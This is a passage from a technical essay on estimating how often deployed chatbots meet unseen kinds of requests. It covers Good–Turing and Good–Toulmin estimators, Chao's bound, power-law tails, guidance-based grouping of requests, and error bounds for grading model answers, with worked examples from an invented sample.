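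Anthropic samples conversations, so one person can supply several. It reports that sampling by user instead has not produced substantively different results in its past work. This suggests that people who supply several conversations do not greatly distort the shares of common tasks, but it is weaker evidence about singletons, which the privacy filter removes from the published results.

### New tasks in the Economic Index

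Anthropic's Economic Index is the closest thing to a published discovery curve for a deployed model. Nearly all the tasks in its February 2026 sample from Claude.ai had appeared before, and far fewer were new than in November. The main text of *Learning curves* does not give the number of new tasks, so readers can't calculate a novelty rate from it.

The company publishes a related running total. In its earlier work, 36% of jobs had at least a quarter of their tasks represented in Claude conversations. By the January 2026 edition the total had risen to 49%, and the February sample barely changed it. The total appears to be leveling off, but it measures new tasks only indirectly. A job is counted only once a quarter of its tasks have appeared, so new tasks can appear without changing the total.

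A fixed task list makes this flattening likely whatever people ask. The bound from the previous section limits the expected novelty rate after *t* requests to *N*/(e*t*), where *N* is now the number of tasks on the list. For a list of 20,000 tasks, roughly the size of O*NET's, and an earlier sample of a million conversations, the limit is 0.7%. Anthropic had several earlier samples by February, so if the mix of tasks had stayed the same, almost no conversations would have involved a task new to the data.

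The mix changed as more casual users signed up, but the number of new tasks fell because the classifier has to match each conversation to a task already in O*NET. A request for help with an unusual home repair may involve a problem that no earlier user had, but it will still count under an existing maintenance task. The result is good evidence that Claude's traffic now rarely reaches unused parts of the task list, but weak evidence on whether the requests within each task are new.

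Anthropic introduced continuous sampling in the June 2026 edition, which allows it to plot new tasks day by day. It also changed other parts of its data pipeline for that edition, so a sudden rise or fall in new tasks at that point might come from the new method.

The LMArena study and the Economic Index define "new" very differently, so the study's figure of 75% new prompts need not contradict the Index. Suppose 1,000 programmers each paste in a different faulty program. All 1,000 conversations can fall under the O*NET task of modifying software to correct errors, which users had brought to Claude long before, so the novelty rate can be near zero. But most of the prompts may have no close match under a similarity threshold, which can put the rate for the same traffic near 75%.

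An analyst with access to one company's prompts could measure both rates on the same sample. Leaving out one prompt at a time also works for similarity thresholds. The share of prompts with no close match elsewhere in the sample estimates the chance that the next prompt will have none. Unlike the LMArena figure, this share does not depend on the order in which the prompts arrived.

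## Predicting beyond the sample

The Good–Turing estimate applies only to the next request. A developer planning for next month, or for ten times as many users, needs to know how many new clusters a large additional sample would contain. In the invented sample of 10,000 requests, 12% of the probability belongs to clusters not yet seen. Another 10,000 requests will add fewer than 1,200 new clusters, because the rate falls each time a new cluster is seen. How fast it falls depends on whether that 12% is divided among thousands of clusters or millions.

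### The Good–Toulmin series

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and he asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published an improvement on Fisher's answer in 1956. Their estimate alternately adds and subtracts these counts, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which gives 75 new species (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015, *Estimating the number of unseen species*).

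For requests, let *t* be the number of further requests divided by the number already in the sample, and let *n*<sub>i</sub> be the number of clusters with exactly *i* requests. Then

expected new clusters = *n*<sub>1</sub>*t* − *n*<sub>2</sub>*t*² + *n*<sub>3</sub>*t*³ − *n*<sub>4</sub>*t*⁴ + …

To see where the signs come from, take a cluster with an expected count of *λ* in the sample. The sample misses it with probability e<sup>−*λ*</sup>, and the further requests include it with probability 1 − e<sup>−*tλ*</sup>. Multiplying the two and expanding the second gives

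e<sup>−*λ*</sup>(1 − e<sup>−*tλ*</sup>) = *t* × *λ*e<sup>−*λ*</sup> − *t*² × *λ*²e<sup>−*λ*</sup>/2 + *t*³ × *λ*³e<sup>−*λ*</sup>/6 − …

Here *λ*e<sup>−*λ*</sup> is the probability of seeing the cluster exactly once, *λ*²e<sup>−*λ*</sup>/2 is the probability of seeing it exactly twice, and so on. Summing each probability over all clusters gives the expected values of *n*<sub>1</sub>, *n*<sub>2</sub> and the rest. The derivation works for any rank-frequency curve. When *t* is very small, only the first term matters, and the forecast is the Good–Turing estimate multiplied by the number of further requests.

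Doubling the invented sample makes *t* equal to 1, and the series begins 1,200 − 240 + 112. If the counts keep falling as cluster size rises, each later term cancels only part of the one before it, so the sum must lie between 960 and 1,072.

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, shows how to put a prediction interval around this forecast. When the sample doubles, the estimated variance is the number of clusters already seen plus the forecast, or about 3,000 here. The standard error is therefore about 55 clusters, and a 95% interval extends about 110 clusters either side of the forecast.

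This interval requires independent requests. Eriksson also covers observations that arrive in batches, such as cards sold in packs, where the packs are independent but the cards in a pack are not. An analyst could treat each user as a pack, count how many users made requests in each cluster, and forecast how many new clusters more users would bring. If no user contributes more than *B* clusters, the forecast's average squared error when the number of users doubles is at most (2*B* − 1) times the expected number of clusters seen, plus the expected number of new ones. With 2,000 seen, 1,000 forecast and a *B* of 4, the typical error could be as large as 122 clusters. *B* has to cover the user with the most varied requests, so one person with requests in hundreds of clusters makes the guarantee useless.

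### Why the series fails past a doubling

When *t* is greater than 1, the powers of *t* grow without limit, and the largest clusters dominate the forecast. For a forecast of the next 30,000 requests, *t* is 3. Each cluster with ten requests then subtracts 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, and each cluster with eleven adds 177,147. One more request in a cluster of ten would have raised the forecast by more than 236,000, although 30,000 requests can open at most 30,000 clusters. The invented sample's largest cluster, with 500 requests, subtracts a 239-digit number.

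The series is still right on average, because the enormous errors in different samples cancel, but an analyst has only one sample.

Cutting the series short does not solve the problem. Suppose that in the invented sample, 75 clusters contain four requests and 60 contain five. At *t* = 3, stopping after one, two, three, four or five terms gives forecasts of 3,600, 1,440, 4,464, −1,611 and 12,969. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that no fixed cutoff works for every distribution. However, the forecasts tend to alternate between too high and too low, so averaging over several cutoffs cancels much of the error.

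Their *smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator* picks the cutoff *L* at random and takes the average forecast:

forecast = sum over *i* of −(−*t*)<sup>*i*</sup> × P(*L* ≥ *i*) × *n*<sub>i</sub>.

The probability P(*L* ≥ *i*) shrinks the later terms. In the version with the best guarantee, *L* is the number of successes in *k* independent trials, each with a success probability of 2/(*t* + 2). The number of trials *k* is ½ log<sub>3</sub>[*nt*²/(*t* − 1)], rounded up. With 10,000 requests and *t* = 3, there are five trials, each with a 0.4 probability of success.

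| Requests in the cluster | Number of clusters | Original coefficient | P(*L* ≥ *i*) | Smoothed coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 3 | 0.922 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 240 | −9 | 0.663 | −5.97 |
| 3 | 112 | 27 | 0.317 | 8.57 |
| 4 | 75 | −81 | 0.087 | −7.05 |
| 5 | 60 | 243 | 0.010 | 2.49 |

Clusters with six or more requests contribute nothing to the forecast. Multiplying each smoothed coefficient by the number of clusters it applies to and adding the results gives about 2,470 new clusters.

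### How far smoothing can reach

Orlitsky and colleagues measure the error as a share of the number of further requests. For the version in the table, the average squared error under the worst possible distribution falls roughly as *n* to the power −log<sub>3</sub>(1 + 2/*t*). They prove that no method can keep this error small once *t* grows faster than log *n*, so a forecast that assumes nothing about the distribution can extend only to values of *t* up to some multiple of log *n*.

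A logarithm grows very slowly. If the analyst ignores constants and accepts a typical error of 10% of the further requests, a sample of 10,000 requests allows a forecast covering about 2.7 times as many further requests. A sample of a million allows 4.5 times as many, and a sample of 100 million allows 6.3 times as many.

Even that standard is loose, because 10% of 27,000 further requests is 2,700 clusters, about as many as the method would forecast. The guarantee has to cover every distribution, and results on real data have been much better. *Hamlet* has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. Orlitsky and colleagues predicted the number of distinct words accurately from a random 20% of the text, and did similarly well using the opening of the play.

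Eriksson tests whether intervals around these longer forecasts are reliable. In simulations with 1,000 observations from a Zipf distribution over 10,000 kinds, he computed intervals meant to contain the true number 95% of the time. Those around the smoothed forecast contained it 77% of the time when the further sample was twice the size of the first, and less than 1% of the time when it was five times the size. The intervals allow for chance variation but not for the bias that smoothing introduces, which was far larger than the interval when the further sample was five times the size of the first.

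His own estimator also uses a coefficient for each count, but a computer chooses the coefficients to minimise a bound on the worst-case error. Its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time at both distances, except with 5,000 equally common kinds, where coverage fell to 78% at five times the sample. The method also performed well on real data, but was not the best on every data set.

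### Chao's lower bound

Forecasts beyond this horizon need an assumption about the unseen clusters. One can assume that there are as few of them as the counts allow, using a formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984:

unseen clusters ≥ *n*<sub>1</sub>² / (2*n*<sub>2</sub>).

The bound follows from the same probabilities as the Good–Toulmin series. The expected number of clusters that the sample missed, *n*<sub>0</sub>, is the sum of e<sup>−*λ*</sup> over all clusters. When each cluster is weighted by its chance of being missed, the average of *λ* is *n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>0</sub> and the average of *λ*² is 2*n*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>0</sub>. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so 2*n*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>0</sub> is at least (*n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>0</sub>)². Rearranging gives the bound *n*<sub>0</sub> ≥ *n*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*n*<sub>2</sub>).

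In the invented sample, the bound is 1,200²/480 = 3,000 unseen clusters, for a total of at least 5,000. The bound holds for average counts over many samples, so a single sample can give too high a figure by chance. The bound also grows with the square of the number of singletons, so a labelling method that produces 10% too many raises the estimate of unseen clusters by 21%, and the result may no longer be a lower bound.

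There is no matching upper bound because, as Orlitsky and colleagues point out, there could be infinitely many clusters too rare to appear in any realistic sample. Estimating the total number of clusters therefore requires further assumptions. A forecast for a limited further sample is easier, because clusters that rare would not appear in it either.

### A power-law tail

The *Pitman–Yor process*, named after Jim Pitman and Marc Yor, makes nearly the opposite assumption, that ever rarer clusters continue without end. It describes how requests arrive one at a time. After *n* requests in *V* clusters,

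probability that the next request opens a new cluster = (*θ* + *aV*)/(*θ* + *n*),

where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how heavy the tail is, and *θ* mainly affects the early part of the sample. The request joins an existing cluster of size *N*<sub>j</sub> with probability (*N*<sub>j</sub> − *a*)/(*θ* + *n*), so large clusters attract more requests.

With *θ* at zero, the chance of a new cluster is *aV*/*n*, the same as under Heaps' law. The expected number of clusters therefore follows the same curve, which for a further sample becomes

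expected clusters after (1 + *t*)*n* requests ≈ *V* × (1 + *t*)<sup>*a*</sup>.

Eriksson recommends the same formula for distant forecasts when the tail follows a power law, with *a* estimated as the number of singletons divided by the number of clusters. Here *a* is 1,200/2,000 = 0.6. Corbet had already noticed that this ratio seemed to stay constant as his butterfly collection grew.

### Two continuations of the same sample

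Suppose Chao's bound is exact and the 3,000 unseen clusters are equally likely. Each then has a probability of 0.12/3,000, or one in 25,000, and appears 0.4 times on average in 10,000 requests. The next 10,000 requests would include 3,000 × (1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>) = 989 of them. The power law with *a* = 0.6 instead gives 2,000 × (2<sup>0.6</sup> − 1) = 1,031 new clusters.

| | 3,000 equally likely unseen clusters | Power law, *a* = 0.6 |
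|---|---|---|
| New clusters in the next 10,000 requests | 989 | 1,031 |
| Total clusters after 100,000 requests | 4,918 | 7,962 |
| Missing mass after 100,000 requests | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Total clusters after 1,000,000 requests | 5,000 | 31,698 |

When the sample size doubles, the two forecasts differ by 42 clusters, less than the standard error of 55, so a second sample of the same size would probably not show which is right. The forecasts are close because both models reproduce the 1,200 singletons and 240 pairs, and those two counts account for most of the Good–Toulmin series when *t* is 1.

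At ten times the sample, about one request in 300 would still start a new cluster under the first model, compared with about one in 21 under the power law. The difference could change a developer's plans, because at the lower rate a team could perhaps look at each such request.

The interval around a distant forecast can hide this disagreement. Eriksson's variance formula for power-law tails gives a 95% interval of about 7,480 to 8,440 for the total after 100,000 requests. This excludes 4,918 by a wide margin, but only because the formula assumes a power law.

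### What the clusters of three can settle

The two models predict different numbers of clusters that appear exactly three times, which can be checked against the sample. If the unseen clusters and the rarest seen ones all have an expected count of 0.4, about 32 of them should appear exactly three times. The power law predicts 112, which is the actual count. For the first model to hold, the other 80 would have to be more common clusters that happened to appear only three times.

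That fix requires changing the rest of the model, because clusters common enough to appear three times would also supply some of the singletons and pairs. But it is easy to find a different model with a limited number of clusters that fits all three counts. In one such model, about 6,340 clusters have an expected count of 0.217 in 10,000 requests, another 476 have an expected count of 2.58, and about 320 are much more common. A sample would then contain, on average, 1,200 singletons, 240 pairs and 112 clusters of three, the same as under the power law.

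Under this model, the next 10,000 requests would open 1,029 new clusters, only two fewer than under the power law. After 100,000 requests there would be about 6,420 clusters and a missing mass of 1.6%, compared with 7,962 and 4.8% under the power law. The total number of clusters would level off at about 7,140, while under the power law it would keep growing.

The clusters of three therefore count strongly against the equally likely model, but they do not establish a power law. Counts of clusters with four, five or more requests would narrow the choice further. However, some model with a limited number of clusters can match any finite list of such counts, so they cannot show that the tail is infinite. The formal tests for a power law described earlier have the same limit, since they use only clusters in the sample.

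Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, prove more generally that any distribution can be approximated as closely as one likes by another that has a power-law tail with any chosen *a* between 0 and 1. For example, suppose one request in 100 million from the model with 5,000 clusters were replaced with a draw from a power law over infinitely many clusters. A sample of 10,000 requests would have at most a 0.01% chance of containing a replacement, so it would almost certainly look the same as a sample from the original model, even though the number of clusters would now be infinite.

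### Limits on the missing mass itself

The missing mass is easier to estimate than the number of clusters if error is measured in percentage points. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for large samples, every method has a worst-case average squared error of at least about 0.25/*n*. With 10,000 requests, that is a typical error of 0.5 percentage points. The Good–Turing estimate's worst case is 0.78 points, so a better estimator could reduce the worst-case error by at most a little over a third.

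An error of half a percentage point is small when the missing mass is 12%, but it is ten times the true value when the missing mass is 0.05%. For rare events, the *relative error*, which is the error divided by the true value, is often more useful. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can make the relative error small for every distribution, however large the sample.

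Their proof uses distributions in which probability halves at each step. Every step after the first splits its probability between two clusters, with a quarter in one and three quarters in the other. Two such distributions can be the same up to a certain step, where they swap the two shares. With a small but fixed probability, samples from both are identical and contain every cluster up to and including the first one of that step, and none after it. The missing masses are then in the ratio 7 to 5, because the unseen second cluster holds three quarters of that step's probability in one distribution and a quarter in the other.

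An estimator depends only on the sample, so it must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer must be wrong by at least a sixth in one of them. The same construction can be repeated each time the sample doubles, so for any estimator there is a distribution on which it keeps failing.

These distributions have light tails, and their missing mass at the critical moment is only about 0.05% for a sample of 10,000. The problem is less severe with heavier tails. In the invented sample, the typical error of 0.39 percentage points is about 3% of the estimated missing mass.

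*Regular variation* is the usual way to state a heavy-tail assumption. It means that as *x* approaches zero, the number of clusters with probability above *x* grows like *x*<sup>−*a*</sup>, apart from a factor that changes very slowly. Favaro and Naulet show that under this condition, the relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>−*a*/2</sup>. When *a* is 0.6, a sample ten times as large halves the error.

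But regular variation describes only what happens as *x* approaches zero, and the power law may begin only at probabilities far too small to detect in the sample. Favaro and Naulet therefore find that no sample size guarantees a given accuracy for all regularly varying distributions. Such a guarantee also requires assuming a limit, at every probability, on how far the tail departs from an exact power law. Under that stronger assumption, which the sample cannot confirm, the Good–Turing estimate is about as good as any method can be.

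In *Non-Bayesian Parametric Missing-Mass Estimation*, Cohen, Routtenberg and Tong (2021) calculate a lower limit on the error for each particular distribution, rather than for the worst one, and use it to improve existing estimates step by step. Their method requires the total number of kinds to be finite and known, so it could suit a fixed list of tasks, such as the one Anthropic uses, but not a set of clusters that may keep growing.

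### When the traffic changes

Every forecast so far assumes that the further requests come from the same mix of traffic as the sample. Suppose the company releases a new feature, and 500 of the next 10,000 requests are about it and form 200 new clusters. Under the power law, the other 9,500 requests would open about 990 clusters. The total, about 1,190, would fall outside the 95% interval around the forecast of 1,031, although the forecast was correct for the old traffic. Seasonal topics such as tax questions can have the same effect, and a quiet holiday period could make the forecast too high.

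Changing traffic also creates two different novelty rates. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study AI systems that generate possible discoveries, check them and retrain on those that pass, which changes the distribution after every round. They point out that a Good–Turing estimate from one round measures only how much of the current distribution that round missed, not how much of the system's output would be new compared with all earlier rounds.

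The same distinction applies to monthly samples of requests. Suppose this month's 10,000 requests include 1,200 singletons, but 900 of them match clusters from earlier months. The estimated novelty rate from this month alone is 12%, but only 3% of the month's requests match nothing in the earlier months. The 3% figure is better for a developer who has kept and studied the earlier samples.

### Checking a forecast on later data

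Eriksson suggests testing a forecasting method by using the earlier part of a sample to predict the later part. For the invented sample, the analyst would use the first 5,000 requests to forecast how many new clusters the second 5,000 add. If the traffic did not change, the second half would add about 700 clusters, give or take 90. If it added 900, the traffic probably changed, and a forecast for the next 10,000 requests would be less reliable.

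The requests need to stay in date order, because shuffling them removes the change over time that the test should detect. Eriksson tested several methods on messages from a social network, first in their true order and then shuffled. Methods that predicted the shuffled data well did not predict the real sequence well. The success with consecutive words from *Hamlet* shows that some sequences are stable enough for these methods, but that result may not hold for prompts from a stream of users.

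The rule for sorting requests into clusters should also stay fixed. If the analyst clusters both halves together, the later requests help define the clusters that the forecast is supposed to predict. Each half should cover whole weeks, or a difference between weekdays and weekends could look like a failed forecast.

The analyst can test a longer forecast by starting from a smaller part of the sample. On the Heaps' law curve in the previous section, the first 1,000 requests contain about 502 clusters, of which 301 are singletons and 60 are pairs. From these counts, Chao's formula gives a total of about 1,260 clusters, however many requests follow. The full 10,000 requests contain 2,000 clusters, so the assumption that the unseen clusters were equally likely would have clearly failed this test, while the power law would have passed.

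This test covers clusters with probabilities down to about one in 10,000. A forecast for 100,000 requests depends on clusters ten times rarer, and the analyst can check that forecast only by collecting more requests.

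## From unseen clusters to uncovered situations

In the invented sample, the next request has a 12% chance of falling in a cluster the analyst has never seen. The share of requests that the developer's rules leave unsettled could be lower, even below 1%, because existing guidance may cover a new kind of request, as with the sonnet about a water meter. Even where no rule applies, the model may answer well by generalising from similar examples.

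Familiar clusters can also contain unsettled cases. Zhang and colleagues generated a query asking for a home-school science curriculum that prepares children for college but leaves out evolution and climate change. Lesson planning is a routine use of a chatbot, but two judge models disagreed about whether the curriculum a model wrote in response followed OpenAI's Model Spec. One judge accepted it because everything in it was accurate, while the other considered leaving out two well-established theories a failure of accuracy.

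If *v* is the cluster novelty rate, then

uncovered share of traffic = *v* × (uncovered share of new clusters) + (1 − *v*) × (uncovered share of familiar clusters).

Suppose that *v*, the share of requests that fall in new clusters, is 12%, and that the rules fail to settle 2% of requests in new clusters and 0.5% of those in familiar ones. Uncovered requests from new clusters are then 0.24% of all requests, and those from familiar clusters are 0.44%. About two thirds of uncovered requests therefore come from familiar clusters, even though a request from a new cluster is four times as likely to be uncovered. Counting clusters gives only *v*, so someone has to compare requests with the rules to find the other two rates.

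### Kinds defined by guidance

Topic is a poor basis for that comparison. The earlier questions about 400 mg and 4,000 mg of ibuprofen share a topic but need different answers. A promise of a cure in an advert and a promise of savings in a board paper have different topics, but one rule about unsupported claims could cover both.

For claims about coverage, a better partition puts two requests in the same kind if the same guidance settles both. Guidance means the rules and worked examples that the developer supplied, and it settles a request if informed readers who apply it agree on which answers are acceptable. Two requests that no current guidance settles belong to the same kind if a single new ruling would settle both.

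Even under this partition, a new kind of request may already be covered, because it may be the first to need a rule that has been in the document all along. The analyst should therefore count new settled kinds and new unsettled kinds separately.

Raters could test whether two requests belong together. One group reads the first request with the full guidance and marks the passages that determine how to answer it. A second group receives only those passages and judges several possible answers to the second request. If its judgments match those of people who had the full guidance, the same passages are enough for both requests. The analyst should then repeat the test with the requests swapped, because a narrow rule may determine how to answer one request but not the other.

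Two further checks are worthwhile. The first tests whether raters' matches are transitive. If raters match request A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the kinds do not form a partition, and a count of singletons has no clear meaning. For the second, some raters should judge the answers without guidance. If they agree with one another as often as raters with guidance do, the agreement may come from common sense rather than the guidance.

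### How often principles settle a case

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, devised a simpler test for single cases. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt and had GPT-4o judge, for each of 21 principles, which answer fitted the principle better or whether neither did. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other.
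- *Conflict*: two principles favour different answers.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer.

In two public datasets used for safety training, 15% to 20% of the pairs were conflicts. Even for those datasets, this is not the share of uncovered requests, because a developer may rank its principles, which settles some conflicts, and indifference does no harm if the two answers are equally good. The prompts also come from collections about harmful content, where conflicts are probably more common than in ordinary traffic.

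Even when there was a consensus, human annotators chose against the principles 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets these choices as misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles people enforce can differ considerably from the written ones. Some of the mismatch may instead come from GPT-4o misapplying the principles.

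*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts 56 rules from a constitution for Claude and applies them to real conversations from WildChat. Five open models judged whether the chatbot's answers complied with each rule. The paper measures their disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 when all five agree and about 0.72 bits when they split four to one. For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85%.

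These percentages probably overstate the gaps in a full set of rules. The judges considered each rule alone, so they could disagree over strange questions that rarely affect how a model should respond, such as whether a spreadsheet formula shows a desire for humanity's benefit. Unanimity is also a strict standard. If five judges each independently made a mistake 5% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous in about 23% of cases even under a perfectly clear rule. However, the percentages could also miss some gaps, because models with similar training may agree on a reading that people would dispute.

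He and colleagues also told the judges how to read the rules, for example narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. This generally reduced disagreement on the five rules that had caused the most. A developer can therefore settle some requests by adding instructions on how to interpret the rules, instead of writing a rule for each request.

How the analyst combines the judges' verdicts can matter more than any of this. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, each pair of judge models agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two judges, was 0.42. Among the queries on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models' answers counted as faulty for 9.7% of queries if a majority of judges had to object to an answer, and for 49.4% if one objection was enough.

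### Which method supports which claim

The methods in this table work with any partition, including one based on guidance, but each result holds only for the partition used.

| Claim | Method that can support it | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| A certain share of traffic lies outside the largest kinds | Top-*k* share | The sample represents the traffic |
| The next request has a certain chance of being of an unseen kind | Good–Turing estimate | Requests are independent, the traffic mix is fixed and the singletons are real |
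| Doubling the sample will reveal a certain number of new kinds | Good–Toulmin series | As for Good–Turing, with correct counts of the other small kinds |
| At least a certain number of kinds exist | Chao's lower bound | As for Good–Turing, and the bound holds only for average counts |
| New kinds will never run out | None, from a finite sample | One must assume an endless tail or endless change in the traffic |
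| The model fails more often on new kinds of request | Grading answers to new and familiar kinds | Graders apply the same standard to both, and the two groups are otherwise comparable |

Only the last claim is about the model's answers. Collecting more requests makes the estimates for the second, third and fourth claims more precise, but those estimates still cannot be evidence that the model fails.

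### The argument from heavy tails

OpenAI's observation that training will always miss some situations can serve as a premise in a longer argument:

1. Rare kinds of request make up a substantial share of traffic, and new kinds keep arriving.
2. Developers can't write a rule or a training example for every kind before it arrives.
3. The model's behaviour on the remaining requests depends on how it generalises from the rules and examples it has.
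4. Developers should therefore rely on broad generalisation, by teaching general values and judgment, more than on covering cases one by one.

The measurements in earlier sections are relevant to the first step. The second step is true, but one rule can cover an unlimited number of kinds. A rule against revealing private addresses applies to film stars, neighbours and people nobody has asked about yet.

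The third step follows from the second, though the generalisation may be very modest. A model that has learned to fix thousands of faulty programs needs to generalise only slightly to fix another. The fourth step therefore needs evidence that many new requests lie far from anything the developer covered, and that broad generalisation handles them better than alternatives such as asking the user a question or declining. Where a mistake would be severe, an unpredictable tail may even favour a strict rule, because nobody can test the model's judgement in advance on cases nobody foresaw.

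One can also object to the first step, because an analyst can make every request new by choosing a fine enough partition, or none new by choosing a coarse enough one. If the analyst can obtain any novelty rate this way, the rate can't show that models need broad generalisation. Reasoning from the finest partition would also lead to the conclusion, which nobody draws, that spam filters need good judgment because nearly every email they receive is a new text.

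One reply is that grouping prompts by the guidance that applies to them settles how finely to divide them. This grouping ignores differences in wording that no rule depends on and keeps differences that change the right answer, even if they barely change a prompt's embedding.

This removes much of the analyst's freedom, but the resolution now depends on the rules. If a developer replaced a long document with "be helpful and avoid harm", and raters accepted that this settled everything, there would be one kind of request and no novelty. Requiring raters to agree on the answers limits this, since vague rules tend to produce disagreement. But splitting one clear rule into ten detailed ones still creates more settled kinds, and so more new ones, even when users ask for the same things.

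The number of new settled kinds is therefore a poor basis for the argument, and the share of requests that remain unsettled is a better one. Unlike a novelty rate, the uncovered share would not fall as the analyst collected more requests if traffic and rules stayed fixed. A kind stops being unseen when the first request of that kind arrives, but it stays uncovered until somebody writes guidance for it.

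The analyst still has to decide how much agreement is enough to call a request settled, and whether the guidance must identify the best answer or only the acceptable ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for instructions on building self-defence tools. All of OpenAI's models declined to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges found every answer compliant. The request is settled if the guidance only has to exclude bad answers, but not if it has to distinguish a bare refusal from a useful one.

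The raters who worked without guidance complicate the reply further. If they agree with one another as often as the other raters do, the agreement comes mostly from the raters' shared background, not from the written rules. A model would need a similar background to apply the rules as the raters do. That would support the argument's conclusion, but the evidence would be the raters' agreement rather than the shape of the tail.

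### Grading the answers

An analyst can grade a model's answers to new requests to find out whether it fails on them. Failure must be defined as more than breaking a rule, because there may be no rule for an uncovered request. A panel could decide afterwards which answers were acceptable, much as a court decides a case that no statute covers.

Suppose graders check 1,000 answers to requests from new clusters and 1,000 from familiar ones, and find 40 failures in the new clusters and 20 in the familiar ones. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.5. The requests in new clusters may also be longer, more technical or in less common languages, any of which could explain the difference. Comparing requests of similar length, language and difficulty would help separate these effects from novelty.

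The analyst can avoid both clusters and a single threshold by plotting the failure rate against each request's similarity to its nearest earlier neighbour. This method still has the weaknesses of embeddings, such as their poor handling of negation and numbers.

If the graders find no failures at all, the failure rate still need not be zero. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

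(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the *rule of three*, if n requests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 10,000 requests, that limit is about 0.03%, so a service with a million requests a day could still have up to 300 failures a day. If the graders notice only 60% of failures, the limit rises to 3/(0.6*n), or 0.05%.

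The rule of three does not require partitioning the requests, and its bound covers familiar and unseen kinds together. This bound is also far tighter than the guarantee for missing mass, which was still 5% for a sample of 10,000 with no singletons. It is tighter because the analyst defines failure as a single category before looking at the data, while the set of unseen clusters depends on which requests happened to be in the sample.

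### New kinds of failure

The rule of three covers only a sample with no failures. When there are some, a developer may want to know how many would remain after fixing every kind of failure found so far. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, provide a suitable estimate. They were studying electricity grids, where operators may have only minutes to find the dangerous faults among more than 100,000 possible ones. They restricted the Good–Turing estimate to the items of interest:

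chance that the next draw is a new item of interest ≈ items of interest seen exactly once ÷ *n*.

Suppose 60 of the 10,000 answers in the invented sample are failures. Raters sort them into 25 kinds, each of which could be prevented by one new ruling, and 15 of these kinds occur only once. The failure rate is 0.6%, and the estimated chance that the next request produces a new kind of failure is 15/10,000, or 0.15%. If the 25 rulings worked perfectly and caused no new problems, the failure rate would fall to about a quarter of its original level.

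With 10,000 requests, the paper's guarantee for this estimate is about 5 percentage points either way, the same as for ordinary missing mass, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.15%. The total failure rate gives a simpler and much tighter upper limit, because new kinds of failure can't be more common than all failures together. With 60 failures in 10,000 requests, the total rate is below about 0.75%.

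Bubeck and colleagues also show how to search for new items of interest across several sources. At each step, their algorithm estimates how much remains to be found in each source, adds a margin that is larger for sources it has tried less often, and draws from the source with the highest total. A developer could use this method to divide graders' time between languages or products. But the failures it finds would not be a random sample of traffic, so the developer could not also use them to estimate the overall failure rate.

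### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers have used similar estimates for tests that find no errors. A *fuzzer* feeds automatically generated inputs to a program and checks for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated each path an input takes through the program's code as a species. After 12 hours of testing an image-processing library, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred only once. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. Since a crash would count as a new species, this was also an upper limit on the chance of a crash. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

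The same test had produced no crashes in 63.6 million inputs by the 12-hour point, so the rule of three puts the chance of a crash below about 0.05 in a million. The Good–Turing limit is about 150 times higher because it includes new paths that would cause no crash.

Suppose an analyst grades one answer from each of the 2,000 clusters in the invented sample and finds no failures. If one good answer showed that the model could handle every request in its cluster, only unseen clusters could contain failures, and the failure rate would be at most about 12%. Grading 2,000 answers chosen at random and finding no failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.15%, without assuming that requests in a cluster are alike.

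Neither limit is strictly valid for this fuzzer, which builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme found that the Good–Turing estimate still performed reasonably well, but added that it applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), later work by Böhme and colleagues found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs. People who try to make a chatbot misbehave adapt similarly, reusing and varying what worked before.

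A fuzzer's inputs are also a poor guide to how often users will encounter a defect. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the estimate to reports from people who test software before release. The data must record every encounter with a defect, because a list with one entry per defect would make every defect a singleton.

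They call the result a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the mean true value was 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the simulated samples, so a developer who relied on it for one release would have had nearly a 50% chance of underestimating the risk.

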